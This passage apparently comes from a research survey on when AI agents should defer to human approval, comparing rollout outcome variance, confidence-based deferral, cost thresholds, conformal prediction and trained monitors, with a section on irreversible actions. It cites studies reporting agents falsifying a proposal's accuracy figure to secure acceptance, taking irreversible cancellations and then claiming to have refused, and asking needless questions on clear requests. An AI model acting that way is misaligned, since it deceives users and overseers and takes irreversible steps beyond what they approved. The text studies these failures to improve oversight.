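He and colleagues then trained the agent with a standard method that corrects the agent's own attempts. Even after this training, the agent took the planner's action with a probability below 1% at every pivotal turn. At 1%, eight rollouts would include that action only about 8% of the time. The training had raised the action's median probability by ten orders of magnitude, so in the original agent the median was below one in a trillion, too low for any practical number of rollouts to find the action.

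Between-action variance misses such a step even if the software calculates it perfectly. Suppose the agent takes the planner's action 1% of the time, and succeeds 59% of the time when it does and 8% of the time when it doesn't. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.51², or about 0.003, compared with 0.16 in state A, although the success rates of the two choices differ by 51 percentage points.

Correcting the two turns after the mistake worked about as well as preventing it, so a pause could come slightly late and still save the task. But household mistakes are often easy to undo. In one case the agent picked up a tomato instead of an egg and only had to put the tomato down.

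Other agents are more likely to recover when they retry. *PIVOT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took failed attempts by a small vision-language model back to the first action that had made success impossible, then let the model try once more from there. The return improved in only 3.3% of failures in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but in 56.6% in the task where retrying helped most. Some of those improvements will have been due to luck.

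Their results also show that a scoring rule can hide or create spread. In Sokoban, all eight attempts at a task had the same return in 48.3% of cases, even though the attempts went wrong in different ways. This never happened in two other tasks, because each step deducted 0.1 points, so failed attempts of different lengths got different returns. Spread that comes from the length of failed attempts is of little use for judging whether the next action matters.

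### Every rollout can misread the request in the same way

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to cancel a flight booked by Sophia Silva. The agent's search shows one reservation but reports two matches, so that one may belong to a different Sophia Silva. In cases like this, most of the earlier agents in the study acted on the one visible record, though most stopped if the search listed both. If every rollout cancels the visible reservation, and the scoring program checks only for a cancelled flight in that name, every return is 1 and the variance is zero.

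Ambiguity often makes rollouts differ. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that vague task descriptions made the details agents passed to their tools 28% less consistent across repeated runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), clarifying the instructions beforehand made agents succeed more reliably when they repeated a task. The dangerous ambiguities are the ones the agent resolves the same way every time. Li and colleagues sorted the critical steps from *Verified Critical Step Optimization* by type of error and classified 13% as misunderstandings of the task.

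### The grader can reward the wrong result

*Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that a GPT-5 agent, asked to ensure that a proposal would be accepted, deleted the section on weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. A grader that rated how convincing the proposal looked would give every rollout that did this a high score.

Graders can also reject good work. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 language models and found that an answer-extraction program had mismeasured the accuracy of one wordy model, Llama-4-Maverick, by 26 percentage points. A fault that affects every rollout equally shifts all the returns together, so it doesn't change their variance.

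### How often agreement is misleading

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Mehta (2026) tested how well agreement between runs predicts correct answers. Agents built on four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total, using tools to search for and read documents. Mehta called a question consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more.

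| Model | Average sequences per question | Correct when consistent | Correct when inconsistent | AUROC for detecting errors | Share of errors on consistent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86% | 60% | 0.62 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 86% | 53% | 0.69 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 87% | 41% | 0.78 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82% | 65% | 0.71 | 25% |

In the last column, a question counts as an error if its most common answer was wrong. Mehta reports the shares for Claude and Llama, and the other two follow from the same breakdown of results.

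Agreement between rollouts helps predict accuracy, which was 82% to 87% on consistent questions and 41% to 65% on inconsistent ones. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both disagreement and errors. After an adjustment for difficulty, the link between agreement and accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude. The AUROC figures are probably a little high too, since Mehta reports the best of several measures for each model.

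Even when a model's runs agreed on a question, about 14% to 18% of answers were wrong. More consistent models made a larger share of their errors on questions where their runs agreed. This is partly because they have more such questions to get wrong, but a gate based on disagreement would still miss those errors.

Suppose the agent had answered only when three runs gave the same answer, and paused otherwise. With Claude, GPT-5 or Llama, it would have paused on 38% to 46% of questions and still got 12% to 13% of the questions it answered wrong. With Gemini, it would have paused on 35% and got 27% of the questions it answered wrong, hardly better than if it had never paused.

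The grader caused some of the apparent errors. On the hardest questions, the grader marked 52 of 61 consistent results wrong, but a single annotator judged that about 30% of those were acceptable answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". A high error rate is also expected on these questions because they were defined as the ones the models mostly got wrong.

These figures cover whole attempts, but an approval gate has to evaluate a single step. Agreement on the second action is closer to what a gate could compare, and it predicted the final result with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

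Ten runs that fail in ten different ways all have a return of 0, so their outcome variance is zero even though their actions differ. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared pairs of attempts at the same customer-service tasks. Pairs of successful attempts scored 0.95 on one measure of action similarity, while pairs of failed attempts scored 0.40. A gate that compared actions as well as returns might therefore catch some failures that outcome variance misses.

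Agreement can be much less reliable than it was in Mehta's study. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answer graduate-level science questions 50 times each. The most common answer was wrong on 48% of the questions where at least 80% of the answers matched. The questions were multiple choice and involved no tools or sequence of actions.

Longer tasks may suit the outcome-variance rule better. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance. For a success-or-failure task with success rate *p*, the average squared distance of the return from 1 splits as

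1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term is the outcome variance, and its share of the total error is *p*. Variance therefore accounts for 90% of the error when an agent fails one time in ten, but only 10% when it fails nine times in ten. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, including on software tasks.

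### Getting alternatives from another model

An outside source can suggest actions that the agent would never try. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed five alternatives at each step of a failed attempt. The same model, prompted as a judge, scored the alternatives and the agent's own action from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues tested an alternative only if it scored above 0.65 and the agent's action scored below 0.45.

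The judge's scores alone would have produced 4,126 training examples, but only 671 passed the test, so most of the actions the judge scored higher did not rescue the task. Testing the alternatives directly, without the judge, produced 1,967 successful examples, so the judge had filtered out about two thirds of the alternatives that worked. Chance affects both success counts, because a single continuation can succeed or fail by luck and the procedure doesn't rerun the agent's own action for comparison.

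Li and colleagues could check success because they knew the correct answers, which an approval gate usually won't have. A gate would also need a different measure, because between-action variance gives almost no weight to rare actions. The software should instead compare the average return after the best alternative with the average return after the agent's own action.

A second model may have the same gaps as the first. All 67 models in Chen's comparison failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share mistakes.

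### Trying different readings of the request

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, describe ProUR, a system that guesses the user's goal several times and estimates which action would follow from each guess. It splits the entropy of the next action in much the same way as the law of total variance splits outcome variance:

total entropy = disagreement between readings + average entropy within each reading

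If the readings lead to different actions, ProUR asks the user. If they agree on an action but it is still uncertain, ProUR checks the facts with its tools. On simulated retail and airline tasks, with a language model playing the users, it succeeded 28.2% of the time, 4.6 points more than the best earlier method, and took fewer steps. The same small model, Qwen3-8B, proposed the readings and acted as the agent, so the system would still miss any reading that the model never generates.

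Applying this idea to outcome variance requires careful scoring. Suppose half the rollouts assume the user means the Sophia Silva on the screen, and half assume the other one. If the software scores each rollout against its own assumption, they can all succeed, and the variance stays at zero. The software needs to score the pending action against both readings. Cancelling the visible reservation then scores 1 under one reading and 0 under the other, so the variance is 0.25, the maximum.

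### Using several graders

Several graders help less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

In one study, language models chose the better of two responses. The errors of ten judges built from small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

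Choosing models from different families doesn't solve the problem. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models assess the same factual claims. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The error correlation was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for mixed pairs. But both models in a mixed pair accepted the same false claim almost as often, in 8.9% of cases compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

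How often two judges make the same mistake depends on each judge's error rate as well as the correlation ρ between their errors. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, both accept a given false claim with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 30%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this probability only from 16.6% to 14.5%, while reducing *p* to 20% at the original correlation lowers it to 9.8%. Using more accurate judges can therefore prevent more shared mistakes than using a more varied panel.

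Disagreement between graders is still a good reason to pause. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing graders on a small set of examples with trusted labels to find the errors they share. For an approval gate, people could check a sample of the rollouts that every grader passed.

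## How does outcome spread compare with deferring when the agent is unsure?

In uncertainty-based deferral, the agent passes a decision to a human when its confidence in its next action is too low. This requires no rollouts, so it takes far less compute than measuring outcome spread. But an agent can be unsure which action to take when the choice doesn't affect the outcome, or sure of an action that may turn out badly.

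### The cost rule

How unsure an agent should be before it asks depends on the costs. Suppose it is right with probability *p*. If it acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a mistake. It should ask when that exceeds the cost of asking, which means when

*p* < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold has a lower expected loss, provided the probabilities are calibrated. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 75%. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%. An agent that overstates *p* by 10 points behaves as if the threshold were 10 points lower.

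This version of the rule assumes the helper is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) replaces the 1 with the helper's chance of being right. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, the 75% threshold drops to 65%, because asking brings less benefit.

An agent using the cost rule still asks when *p* is very low, unlike one using a variance threshold. An agent that has already run rollouts could estimate *p* from them and use the cost rule directly. Neither rule accounts for help working better in some cases than in others, so calibration alone isn't enough to decide when to intervene.

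### Measuring confidence

The uncertainty signals that need the least computation come from token probabilities, which can be averaged over the text of an action. Perplexity, a common measure, is high when the model assigned low probability to the words it generated. These measures also react to wording, so an agent that could phrase the same command in several ways may appear unsure. Some model providers don't release token probabilities.

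Software can also ask the model how confident it is, but the answers may carry little information. In Li and colleagues' *From Uncertainty to Action*, one agent reported 100% confidence at 86% of steps. A variant called P(True) has the model judge whether its action is right and uses the probability of the word "true" as the measure of confidence.

Another option is to sample several actions, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how much they disagree. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) compared this with token probabilities on 2,411 ALFWorld steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled helpful or unhelpful. The best token-probability measure separated helpful from unhelpful steps with an AUROC of 0.71. The best measure based purely on disagreement reached about 0.67, although it required several samples per step.

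Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a set of plausible actions with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with language models.

1. The model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. In about 400 practice cases with known answers, the researchers record the probability that the model gave the correct option.
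3. They find the cut-off that the correct option reached in, say, 85% of those cases.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks a person to choose.

If a robot were told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there were a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, it would keep both options and ask. In a multi-step test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of trials and asked for help at 58% of steps. With a simpler threshold, it needed help at 72% of steps to succeed in 72% of trials. Without help, it succeeded in 38% of trials.

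The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. With GPT-3.5, an older model biased towards certain answer letters, the plans still met their target, but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%. The guarantee does require new tasks to resemble the practice cases, the person to answer correctly and the robot to carry out the chosen action successfully. The last condition excludes most of the randomness that outcome variance measures.

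### Uncertain about what?

An agent may not know which action is right, may not know what the user wants, or may face an outcome that depends on chance. A person who understands the problem can help the agent choose an action, and the user can tell it what they want. Nobody can predict a chance event, such as the file server dropping its connection, but a person may know a safer way to move the files.

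Kiyani and colleagues argue that the uncertainty worth acting on depends on both the agent and its helper. In their examples, a household robot needs the resident to say which objects are fragile, and an agent solving a maths problem needs someone to check a particular step. A single confidence score for the agent can't show which kind of help to get or whether any is available.

Agents also ask questions when they don't need to. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), models in a small simulated workspace asked questions such as "Which draft do you mean?" on 82% to 93% of requests that were already clear. The researchers used a rule-based program to identify unnecessary questions and checked its results against people's judgements. In four model families, the models' internal activity represented the right answer even when they asked. Counting an agent's questions is therefore a poor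 way to measure its uncertainty.

### When the signals disagree

The table shows five invented situations for the cloud-storage agent. Each is a success-or-failure task in which every later step goes well. When the agent is undecided between two options, it is equally likely to choose either.

| Situation | Action entropy (bits) | Total variance | Between-action variance | Can a person improve the result? |
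|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn between two search wordings that both work | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Torn between two projects, one of them the right one | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Sure of a file transfer that fails 30% of the time, with no alternative | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | No |
| Sure of the same transfer, but a person knows a method that never fails | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | Yes |
| Sure of the wrong project | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

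An agent that defers when its action entropy is high would interrupt someone about the search wording. Ren and colleagues' method has a similar problem when a person asks for a soda and either of two drinks would do. They extended their guarantee to cases with several acceptable options, but if the two drinks tie for the model's highest probability, either both reach the cut-off or neither does, and the robot asks in both cases. An agent that defers on outcome spread would not ask, because both choices end equally well.

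The file transfer could go well or badly, but entropy doesn't reflect this at all because the agent has no doubt about what to do. Total variance does reflect it but, as in the earlier file-server example, doesn't show whether a person could help.

*Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) makes a similar criticism of training methods that branch at high-entropy steps, noting that entropy reflects "only local ambiguity". Its method instead learns from the gain each intervention produced in the rollouts.

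### How models decide whether to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models apply anything like the cost rule. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions: whether guests would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would rate higher. Six of the models also faced moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human, though no human received the escalated cases.

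In the main test, the prompt included a simple statistical prediction and its accuracy, such as "91% of applications were approved" for applicants with high credit scores. The researchers used these prompts to find each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The threshold was 91% for GPT-5-nano, but only 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, so the latter two usually acted even when the prediction was little better than a coin toss. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100%, so they would escalate more than half the time even if the prediction were certain to be right.

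Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious, and a model's confidence did not determine its caution. When the prompt didn't state an accuracy, Mixtral 8x7B behaved as though it were right 97% of the time, yet it was one of the two models with thresholds above 100%. Across all models and conditions, 66% of the accuracy estimates implied by the models' behavior were too high. On the driving dilemmas, every model escalated at least 68% of the time, which seems reasonable when there is no agreed answer.

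The researchers then set the penalty for a mistake at four times the penalty for escalating, so the correct threshold was 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

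Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected cost and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost no errors, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data. But when the prompt left out the accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When mistakes cost four times as much as escalating, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The model had learned to apply the cost rule, but an agent in the middle of a task would still need a reliable value for *p*.

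### Updating confidence during a task

Shaikh's method estimates *p* continuously while a model writes an answer. It starts with the model's usual success rate and adjusts the odds of success after every token:

new odds = old odds × (how common the signal is in successes / how common it is in failures)

If the model usually succeeds 60% of the time, its odds of success are 1.5. If the latest signal is twice as common in failures as in successes, the odds halve to 0.75 and *p* falls to 43%. Shaikh learns these ratios from past attempts with known results, because a model can have low entropy and still be wrong.

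The best threshold also changes over time. Waiting uses a little computation but provides more evidence, so it can be worth continuing even when *p* is low. In a simulation where the main model succeeded 60% of the time and the helper 90%, Shaikh's full method got 96.0% of tasks right and handed over 40% of them. A rule that reacted to single signals got 91.0% right on about the same budget, though it reached 95.6% on a slightly larger one. A version that ignored the value of waiting handed over 62% of tasks at the first token.

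The simulation satisfied the method's assumptions by design, including that the signals were independent of each other and that the helper did equally well on hard and easy tasks. Shaikh warns that the second assumption explains how the combined system could beat the helper. In a further simulation, 30% of the failures produced the same signals as successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, because those failures looked like successes.

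The test on real models was narrower. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, attempted 257 short programming tasks and could hand over to a 7B model from the same family. The small model solved 62.3% on its own and the large one 80.9%. With handovers allowed during the attempt, the two models together solved 74.7%. The small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Handing over only after the small model finished took 43% more tokens to reach about the same accuracy. This count weights tokens from both models equally, though each token from the large model takes more computation.

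The estimate of *p* separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.76. The large model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so even a correct alarm often could not have led to a solution. This test used one fixed threshold rather than the theory's changing thresholds, and the models wrote code without taking actions in an environment.

### Confidence in a single action

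An agent's action can look sensible and still fail because of something the agent can't see. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid shell command that fails because a file or permission is missing. The paper's method uses the outcomes of similar past actions to estimate whether an action will advance the task.

After each task, a language model reviews the record five times and labels each step productive or unproductive by majority vote. The software stores each label with the action, its result and the original confidence rating. Before a new action, it retrieves two similar productive steps and two unproductive ones and gives them to the critic model, which then rates its confidence in the action. This requires no further training.

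On recorded web tasks with GPT-5.4, the average gap between confidence and actual success was 0.18 with this method, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.71 for perplexity. The scoring exaggerates overconfidence for all three methods because it counted a step as correct only if it matched the recorded human action, and only 19% did. Under more lenient labels from an AI judge, the gaps were 0.08, 0.42 and 0.59.

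Perplexity did worse than chance on these web tasks, with an AUROC of 0.34. Actions to which the model assigned lower probability were more often correct. On Piatrashyn and colleagues' household tasks, its AUROC was 0.68. A threshold that works in one environment may therefore select the wrong steps in another, and developers would need to test the signal on their own tasks before using it.

### The most uncertain step is often not the best one to correct

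*From Uncertainty to Action* measures how intervening at a given step changes the outcome, not just whether the step looks wrong. Li and colleagues took 1,864 attempts by two agents on simulated phone apps, household tasks and online shopping. They returned to every step before the last one, inserted a message and let the agent finish. The message came from a language model in one of four roles: the agent reflecting on its own work, a critic checking the work, a stronger model supplying the next action, or an adviser with notes on past failures. The roughly 82,000 resulting continuations show where each kind of help changed the score.

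Uncertainty was reasonably good at identifying failing attempts. A classifier that combined 14 measures based on token probabilities had an AUROC of up to 0.73 on the phone-app tasks. But no measure reliably found the step where help would do the most good. Even for the best one, P(True), the correlation between its ranking of the steps in a failed attempt and their ranking by measured benefit was typically only 0.15. P(True) was also one of the worst measures for finding failed attempts, so the measure that best predicts failure may be the wrong one for deciding when to get help.

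The best step for intervening also depended on the kind of help. Rankings of an attempt's steps under the four kinds of help were only weakly correlated, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. The best step usually wasn't the one with the first mistake either. In attempts that help could rescue, a language model judging in hindsight tended to place the first error in the last third, while the most useful steps for intervening were in the middle.

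Li and colleagues used these measurements to train a monitor called VoS, short for "value of steering". It uses all the uncertainty measures to predict how much the score would change if the agent got help, and intervenes when the prediction passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to limit how often VoS intervened in attempts that would have succeeded without help. VoS raised scores by an average of 7.8 points across 12 settings and beat the best of five existing uncertainty-based triggers in 11 of them. Uncertainty measures can therefore help decide when to intervene, but training VoS took tens of thousands of trial interventions, and a developer would need new ones for human approvers.

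### Cost, stakes and overconfidence

| Signal | Extra computation | Simulator needed | Reflects stakes | If the agent is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | No | No | Usually misses it |
| Stated confidence | One short model call per step | No | Only if the prompt gives the costs | Usually misses it |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | Several model calls per step | No | No | Misses it if the samples agree |
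| Conformal prediction | Two short model calls per step, plus practice cases | No | Only through the chosen error rate | Asks more often if the practice cases reveal the problem |
| Experience bank | One longer model call per step, plus five reviews after each task | No | No | Can catch mistakes similar to earlier ones |
| Outcome spread | Many rollouts per step | Yes | Yes, if the score includes losses | Misses it if every rollout ends the same way |

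For most tasks, the greatest practical disadvantage of outcome spread is that it needs a simulator. Deferring when the agent is unsure doesn't need one, so it also works with live services that software can't simulate.

Outcome spread has an advantage when the stakes vary. An agent may be equally confident about deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database, but the returns from rollouts can include the loss from a mistaken deletion. The cost rule can also account for stakes if someone estimates what a mistake would cost. If asking costs $5, an action with a 2% chance of error should go ahead when the error would cost $100, because the expected loss is $2, and should wait when the error would cost $10,000, because the expected loss is $200.

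The two approaches weigh large losses differently. A 50% chance of losing $10 and a 1% chance of losing $500 have the same expected loss, $5, so the cost rule treats them alike. The variance, in squared dollars, is 25 for the first and 2,475 for the second. Someone who especially fears large losses might prefer the variance rule, but the measured variance reflects the $500 loss only if that loss occurs in the rollouts.

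When an overconfident agent makes the same mistake in every sample, neither outcome spread nor the agent's own uncertainty will flag it. If the rollouts all fail, however, their low average return still reveals the mistake. A confidence score can improve only if it uses evidence from outside the current attempt, such as Zeng and colleagues' records of past actions.

### Has anyone compared them at equal numbers of interruptions?

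No published study appears to have compared outcome spread with uncertainty-based deferral on language-model agents at equal numbers of interruptions. The robot-arm study by He, Cao and Ciocarlie is the closest, but it held success constant rather than the number of interruptions, and its variance estimates were probably poor.

Several studies control the number of interruptions while comparing other signals. In ALFWorld, Piatrashyn and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-80B, hand individual steps to GPT-5.2 when its perplexity was high. Success rose from 68.3% to 80.8% with 1,447 calls to GPT-5.2 over 400 tasks. Making 1,487 calls at random raised it to 77.0%, so most of the improvement came from a stronger model taking some of the steps. The remaining 3.8 points could be due to chance. Many of the perplexity-based calls also came late, because the small model's perplexity rose as a failing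 attempt went on.

Zeng and colleagues compared confidence signals by letting an oracle correct the three least confident steps in each recorded task. A task counted as a success only if every step was right after the corrections. On the web tasks, success rose from 2.1% to 23.7% with their method and to 20.7% with perplexity. Choosing the steps perfectly would have raised it to 34.9%. The oracle never made a mistake, and its corrections didn't change what the agent saw next, so these figures are better evidence of how well each method chooses steps than of what human review would achieve.

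Li and colleagues allowed between one and five interventions per attempt in live runs on the phone-app tasks, and VoS scored highest at every limit. They also trained a version of the monitor on the average result of rollouts in which the agent continued alone. With one intervention allowed, the agent completed 72.1% of tasks using that version, 73.6% using VoS and 69.0% without help. The gap between the two monitors is smaller than the variation between test splits. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to testing rollouts as a trigger, but it used their mean rather than their spread.

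## What do irreversible actions and rare harms require?

A mistake in an irreversible action can't be corrected later, so waiting can be worthwhile even when the action looks good on average. Rollouts are also a weak guide to the worst cases, because a rare, severe loss may not appear in any of them.

### The value of waiting

Economists developed the argument for waiting by studying decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave an early version. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, presents it as a choice over two periods. Someone either acts or waits in the first period, then learns what the action is worth before the second. If they waited, they can still act, but they can't undo an action they have already taken.

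Suppose the cloud-storage agent wants to delete an old backup, which would save $100 in storage. There is a 2% chance that the backup holds the only good copy of something that would cost $3,000 to recreate. The expected value of deleting it now is

0.98 × $100 + 0.02 × ($100 − $3,000) = $40

so the deletion looks worthwhile. But suppose the agent could wait a week, at a cost of $5, while an employee checks the backup. If the employee always reaches the right answer, the company deletes the backup only when nobody needs it, and waiting is worth

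0.98 × $100 − $5 = $93

Waiting is $53 better on average than deleting now, even though deleting now has a positive expected value. The calculation uses plain averages, so the result doesn't depend on the company being especially afraid of losses.

Waiting helps only if the company learns something in the meantime, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. If nobody checks the backup, the agent deletes it a week later anyway, and the company has spent $5 on the delay. Approval without checking is therefore worse than no pause. If the employee notices a needed backup with probability *q* and never objects to a harmless deletion, waiting is worth $35 + $58*q*, which is better than deleting now if *q* is above about 9%.

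Deleting now is better than waiting if the company can restore a deleted backup for $10. The chance of a mistake is still 2%, but deleting now is worth 0.98 × $100 − 0.02 × $10 = $97.80, compared with $93 for waiting.

Irreversible actions also make the timing of a correction more important. In the simulated household, correcting the agent just after its mistake rescued about as many attempts as preventing the mistake. But a late correction can't restore a deleted file, and *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an early irreversible action can limit the corrections available for the rest of a task.

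### What makes an action reversible

An undo command doesn't guarantee that someone can undo the damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for full restoration. The software must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The paper uses these conditions to sort actions into five levels.

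| Level | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside the agent | Go ahead |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
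| R4 | Nobody can reverse it or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action's level of reversibility often depends on details that the command's name leaves out. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. In another, the software closed a browser tab with unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

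People can also disagree about the right level. Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI's help, and only 75 of the ratings matched those already in the researchers' registry. Another 67 were more cautious, partly because the two sets of ratings were based on different assumptions about who might see a change.

Some agents act more cautiously when they can't undo an action. In one set-up in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. But an agent may raise a concern too late. When Qwen3.5-27B cancelled a reservation despite a second possible match, it mentioned the other match in 63% of cases, but only after the cancellation had gone through. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. An approval gate avoids this problem by holding the action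 until a human approves it.

### Why rollouts miss rare losses

If a loss occurs in a share *p* of rollouts, the chance that *n* independent rollouts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the loss occurs in 2% of rollouts, the chance that 20 rollouts all miss it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

In state D, where a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and loses 50 points, 20 rollouts would therefore show zero variance about two times in three. Otherwise, the estimate would be far too high, since even one disaster would give a measured variance of about 124, more than twice the true value of 51.

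Observing *n* rollouts without a loss still puts an upper limit on the loss rate *p*. The usual 95% limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where the left side is the probability of seeing no losses in *n* rollouts.

| Rollouts with no loss | Chance of missing a 2% loss | Highest loss rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
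| 5 | 90% | 45% |
| 20 | 67% | 14% |
| 40 | 45% | 7% |
| 100 | 13% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Almost zero | 0.1% |

Bounding the rate at 1% therefore takes about 300 rollouts. Running 300 at every step of a 30-step task would require 139,500 simulated steps. Even a 1% bound may be too loose, since a 1% chance of losing a database worth $1 million has an expected cost of $10,000.

These limits also apply only to the simulator. If it models the old backup as a spare copy, all 3,000 rollouts can end well even though the real backup is the only good one. A more informative test, which would also take less compute, would be to assume that the backup is the only copy and run a few rollouts from there. This would show how bad the loss could be, though someone would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be true.

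### Counting only losses

Variance counts unexpectedly good and unexpectedly bad outcomes alike, so state E, with its rare windfall, scored the same as state D, with its rare disaster. Two other measures count only the bad outcomes.

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, with gains and harmless outcomes counted as zero. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The table shows both measures for the two gambles from the comparison with the cost rule, and for a third that can only bring a gain.

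| Gamble | Variance (squared dollars) | Expected loss | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of losing $10 | 25 | $5 | $10 |
| 1% chance of losing $500 | 2,475 | $5 | $100 |
| 1% chance of gaining $500 | 2,475 | $0 | $0 |

In the second gamble, a fifth of the worst 5% of cases lose $500 and the rest lose nothing, so the average loss across that 5% is $100. This gamble has the same variance as the third and the same expected loss as the first. Expected loss suits a company that can absorb an occasional $500 loss, but conditional value at risk is more suitable if one large loss would do lasting damage.

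Neither measure makes rare losses easier to find. The worst 5% of 20 rollouts is a single rollout, so conditional value at risk would also be zero two times in three for the loss that has a 2% chance of occurring. But a developer can estimate expected loss without rollouts, using incident records for the probability of the loss and the cost of recovery for its size.

### Weighing success against irreversible errors

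Liu and colleagues included a penalty for irreversible errors in SURE-Act, their controller that chooses between asking the user, searching, and making a reversible or an irreversible change. It picks the option with the highest predicted value of

*s* − λ*c* − η*r*

Here *s* is task success, *c* is the cost of the agent's interactions, and *r* is 1 if the agent takes an irreversible action without the required authorisation and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and η scale the two penalties, and both were 1 by default. One unauthorised irreversible action therefore counted as much as one failed task, which is far too little for an action such as erasing a customer database.

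Trying each available kind of action at the 1,036 decision points in the training data gave 3,115 outcomes. The agent took an unauthorised irreversible action in 3% to 5% of them, whichever kind of action came first. Asking the user one question evidently did not stop the agent from taking such an action later.

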